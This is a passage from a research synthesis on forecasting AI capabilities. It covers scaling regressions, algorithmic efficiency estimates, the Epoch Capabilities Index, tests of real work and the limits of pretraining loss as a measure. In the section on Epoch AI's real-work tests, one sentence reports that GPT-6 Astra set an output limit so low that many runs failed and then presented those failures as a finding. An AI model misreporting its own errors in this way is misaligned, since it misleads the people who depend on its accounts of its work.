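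The regression also compares models at equal compute, not equal parameter count. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, but Meta trained the second on far more tokens, using about nine times as much compute. Under the regression equation, the extra compute accounts for a gain of about 0.74 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to 47%. Someone comparing models by size would attribute that gain to the model family. The developer's share at equal size could therefore be larger than 14–18%.

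The developer effect could be larger still in interactive tests. MMLU-Pro is a static exam that tests knowledge, while in dialogue games post-training has produced wide gaps between models with the same base. Mertens and colleagues leave other kinds of evaluation to future work. On MMLU-Pro, training on similar questions may account for part of the developer effect.

### Faster and slower estimates of efficiency gains

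A shared gain of 7.5-fold between the midpoints of the first and last periods amounts to about 3.5-fold per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold per year. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold.

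MIRI tracks the models that set new records for reaching a given capability with little compute, whereas the period effect averages over all models and excludes each developer's constant advantage. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold reductions in the data of Mertens and colleagues also imply much faster rates than 3.5-fold. Their period effect is 0.70 in the second period and 0.69 in the third, so the entire shared gain came before the middle of 2024.

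*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the best models reach at a given level of pretraining compute. It uses about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and checks curves fitted to earlier generations against later releases. On four of six benchmarks, the curves fit the later releases well, with errors below 2% in the share of models they covered. This supports using compute as a guide to the best attainable score on those benchmarks. In mathematical reasoning, the best attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising, which agrees with the larger efficiency gains that Mertens and colleagues found on MATH.

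Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a problem with almost all estimates from released models. Developers choose how much to spend on a model after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If they save their largest runs for their best methods, a regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. If good methods let them succeed with smaller models, the regression underestimates the effect of compute. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when data size and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill was criticizing an earlier study, but adding a constant for each developer to the regression would not solve the problem, because a company can make this choice separately for every model.

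Experiments also cast doubt on using a single compute factor at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, who is also an author of the "secret sauce" paper, retrained models with and without important innovations. At small scales, they could explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as compute grows. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain that does not depend on scale at 2.6-fold over the whole period.

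Such a method makes the slope steeper, so the regression would count its benefit as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope had changed over time and found no significant difference. The estimated slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but with a standard error of 0.19, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.5 or more.

### After reasoning models

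The data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute the models used when answering. Adding them hardly changes the variance shares but lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though compute remains the largest factor.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding and search, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The 5,000-fold growth between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 is therefore a poor guide to how leading models improved after early 2025.

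Such methods can still spread between companies, leaving those with the most compute ahead. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that distillation may reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage across a broad range of abilities. DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, if a speculative estimate of o1's compute is right. Epoch AI nevertheless expects total compute to be the most important factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

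## What can a forecaster read from a leaderboard trend?

A public leaderboard usually gives scores, release dates and developers' names, but not the training compute or parameter counts that the studies above relied on. Analysts draw three trends from leaderboards, and each can be used to answer a different question.

| Trend | Question | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Best score over time | How well will the best model do at a future date? | Larger models, better methods, more spending, and the number of models released |
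| Score at a fixed size over time | How much will a model that fits the same hardware improve? | Better data, architecture and post-training, and longer training |
| Score by size at a fixed date | How much better is a larger model today? | Size, plus any differences between the families that release small and large models |

Suppose the best score rises by 1.0 in log-odds in a year when the largest models triple in size. If a tenfold increase in size adds 0.5, tripling adds about 0.24, and the other 0.76 comes from other sources. A forecaster who extends the best-score line by another year assumes that both contributions will continue. If a chip shortage kept models at their present size, the forecast gain should fall to 0.76.

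That calculation needs parameter counts, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for their leading models. Outsiders therefore cannot plot the third trend for most frontier models, and they can plot the second only for open models. Price is a poor substitute for size because it also reflects profit margins and hardware. Inferring size from benchmark scores, as with GPT-4.5, makes the argument circular.

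A lag in months is easier to measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored about the same as the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. This comparison places GLM-5.3 on the trend in best scores and doesn't require knowing the size of its competitors. The lag could come from less compute, weaker methods or both, and the comparison doesn't show which.

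Even the trend in top scores can change pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score on its general index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the later gain. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which no one could have predicted from a chart of scores against dates.

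### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

A trend on a single benchmark ends when models approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends it by combining 39 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which uses no information about size, compute or release date:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

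C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place the rest on the same scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and model B has been tested only on the hard one, where it scores 50%. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, A's scores imply that the hard benchmark is 2 units harder than the easy one. B is therefore 2 units more capable than A and should score about 88% on the easy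 benchmark.

The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI notes that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate.

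Small differences on the index deserve little weight. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 had an uncertainty interval from about 152 to 158. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart listed them at 169 and 166, revisions as large as the gap between the models.

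The overall trend has been more dependable. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their original units per year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That converts to about 13 or 16 index points per year, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale. The top score rose from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, or roughly 16 points per year. This is consistent with the extrapolation, although one year is a short test.

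### Where benchmarks disagree

Combining the benchmarks makes sense only if they rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time.

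That figure is too high for choosing between current models, because the data mix old and new models and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. If the models' general capability varied only half as much, as it might among one year's releases, the correlation would fall to about 0.4 and the agreement to 64%. The same problem affects the index's strongest result in predicting agent performance. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks, but those models also came from several years.

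Some of the disagreement follows developers. For Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the researchers applied principal component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark listed a similar positive weight. The second separated these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
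|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level maths problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

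The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component was nicknamed "Claudiness". Claude models therefore tended to do better on the agent tasks, and worse on vision and very hard maths, than other models of equal general capability.

A forecaster who predicts agent performance from a general index alone would therefore probably underestimate Claude models and overestimate OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models scored above prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, but below prediction on GeoBench, a test that includes images.

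The second component was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. The researchers also filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models, which could have exaggerated the family pattern if those were often from the same developer. The models are also old now, and the newest of the ten is GPT-5, from 2025. In Lee's 2026 comparison, though, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the maths version of the index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

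One component may dominate because models have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or because developers are working on many unrelated abilities at once to meet customer demand. Both would produce the same rising index, but only a shared ability would help on a new kind of task that no developer has trained for. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. In LM Playschool, training helped far more on familiar games than on new ones, which also seems to show that gains from training transfer only partly to new tasks.

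### Epoch AI's test of real work

The most recent comparison of an index with practical tasks comes from Epoch AI. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It tried each task once, without human help.

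People graded the work of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against the items on which Epoch AI would judge an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that both models met 65% of these items on average, but warn that this does not mean 65% of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

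In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models in November, and the two leaders' successors were no longer level. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Neither met the employee standard on any task.

A 17-point gap is large, but a test of this kind has few tasks. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, the 95% interval around a 17-point lead would run from about 0 to 34 points. Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Such removals keep the test difficult but make its average score unsuitable for measuring progress over time.

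A larger test ranked the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but judged it poor at software engineering. Epoch AI's result is therefore good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ substantially on particular work, but not that Claude models are generally better workers.

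The difficulty setting can affect a trend as much as the choice of task. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at that difficulty but only 17% at the hardest setting. Models would therefore seem much closer to mastering the game if a forecaster tracked only the base-difficulty results than if they tracked only the hardest setting.

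### A forecast that has come due

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts agent scores from general capability. It compares six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, then uses one that has two steps. The first step uses a future model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous replies. The second uses that rating to predict the model's agent score.

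One forecast for SWE-bench Verified scores at the start of 2026 was 87% for the best agents and 54% for general-purpose agents with little tuning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model scored about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program that lets a model run commands.

The forecast was about 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for simple agents. The comparison is rough because the simple program was not the one in the original data. But the advantage from elaborate agent software was only about 7 points, compared with the predicted 33. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that use more computation while answering.

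This record supports using a general trend to forecast the best agent score about a year ahead, but it gives less support for predicting how a particular model will perform with particular software. Competition between families also helps the best-score forecast. If one developer neglects coding, another can still set the record, so the top score can follow the trend even when most models fall below it.

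### Which results reach the leaderboard?

A forecast based on a public rating is skewed by any selection in that rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The study also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models for the kinds of questions arena users ask.

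LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed parts of the analysis. It replied that all developers could submit models, and that one developer choosing to submit more did not make the process unfair to the others. It also objected to simulations that treated the private versions as equally good. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the highest-rated one selects partly for quality and not only for luck.

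Both effects can occur together, and the size of the part due to luck depends on how noisy the ratings are. Among 27 equally good versions, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 10 points if the standard error is 5. New votes on the released model would gradually remove this error, but not an advantage from training on arena data. A forecaster should therefore wait for post-release ratings and be careful when comparing developers that had very different access.

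The ECI has a related weakness because some of its scores come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI reduces the problem by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, but still sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

### Can one pretraining measure capture capability?

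*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for comparing developers by perplexity instead of benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7. On average, such a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Under this proposal, developers would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

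The proposal included OpenAI's own record of loss, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open maths problems. Loss therefore has some connection with abilities that matter. It also reflects the combined effects of size, data and architecture, so it can show improvements that a parameter count would miss.

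The trend in pretraining loss has not been steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

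Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing their training or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The next table gives some of his figures, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. The capability scores come from Anthropic's index.

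| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These examples show that pretraining loss alone does not capture capability, as Kaplan argues. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning.

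Loss can still be informative. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted one equation to 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base model's perplexity and the release date together explained 90% of the variance in ECI scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points per year, about 52% of the rate for the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress among these models therefore seems to have come from outside pretraining.

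That share may not hold for the leading closed models, and it could rise if a cap made developers put more effort into post-training. The 19 models also come from a limited number of developers. Restricting the analysis to a single developer's models changed the estimate more than other checks did, though it stayed within the error bars.

Losses are hard to compare across model families from different developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their numbers are not on a common scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that tokenizers and training data affect the score, and suggests looking first at changes within a family. Outside evaluators could test every base model on the same hidden text, as Ivanov did with open models. They would still need separate tests of what each model can do after post-training.

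### How to read a scaling plot

1. Check what the horizontal axis measures. Dates give no estimate of the effect of size, and parameter counts may be total or active.
2. Convert scores to log-odds, allowing for guessing, and set aside results close to the guessing rate or 100%.
3. Draw a separate line for every family with at least three well-spaced sizes. If these lines are flatter or steeper than the pooled line, use them to predict a larger model from the same developer.
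4. Count the families as well as the models.
5. Find out who ran the tests, at what reasoning effort and with what software. Ask how many versions the developer tried before publishing one.
6. For a dialogue or agent task, look for the family's results on similar interactive tasks before using a general index. If there are none, give a wide range.
7. Hide the newest models, refit the line and see how badly it predicts them. Make the forecast's range at least as wide as those errors, and wider still if the forecast goes further ahead than this test did.
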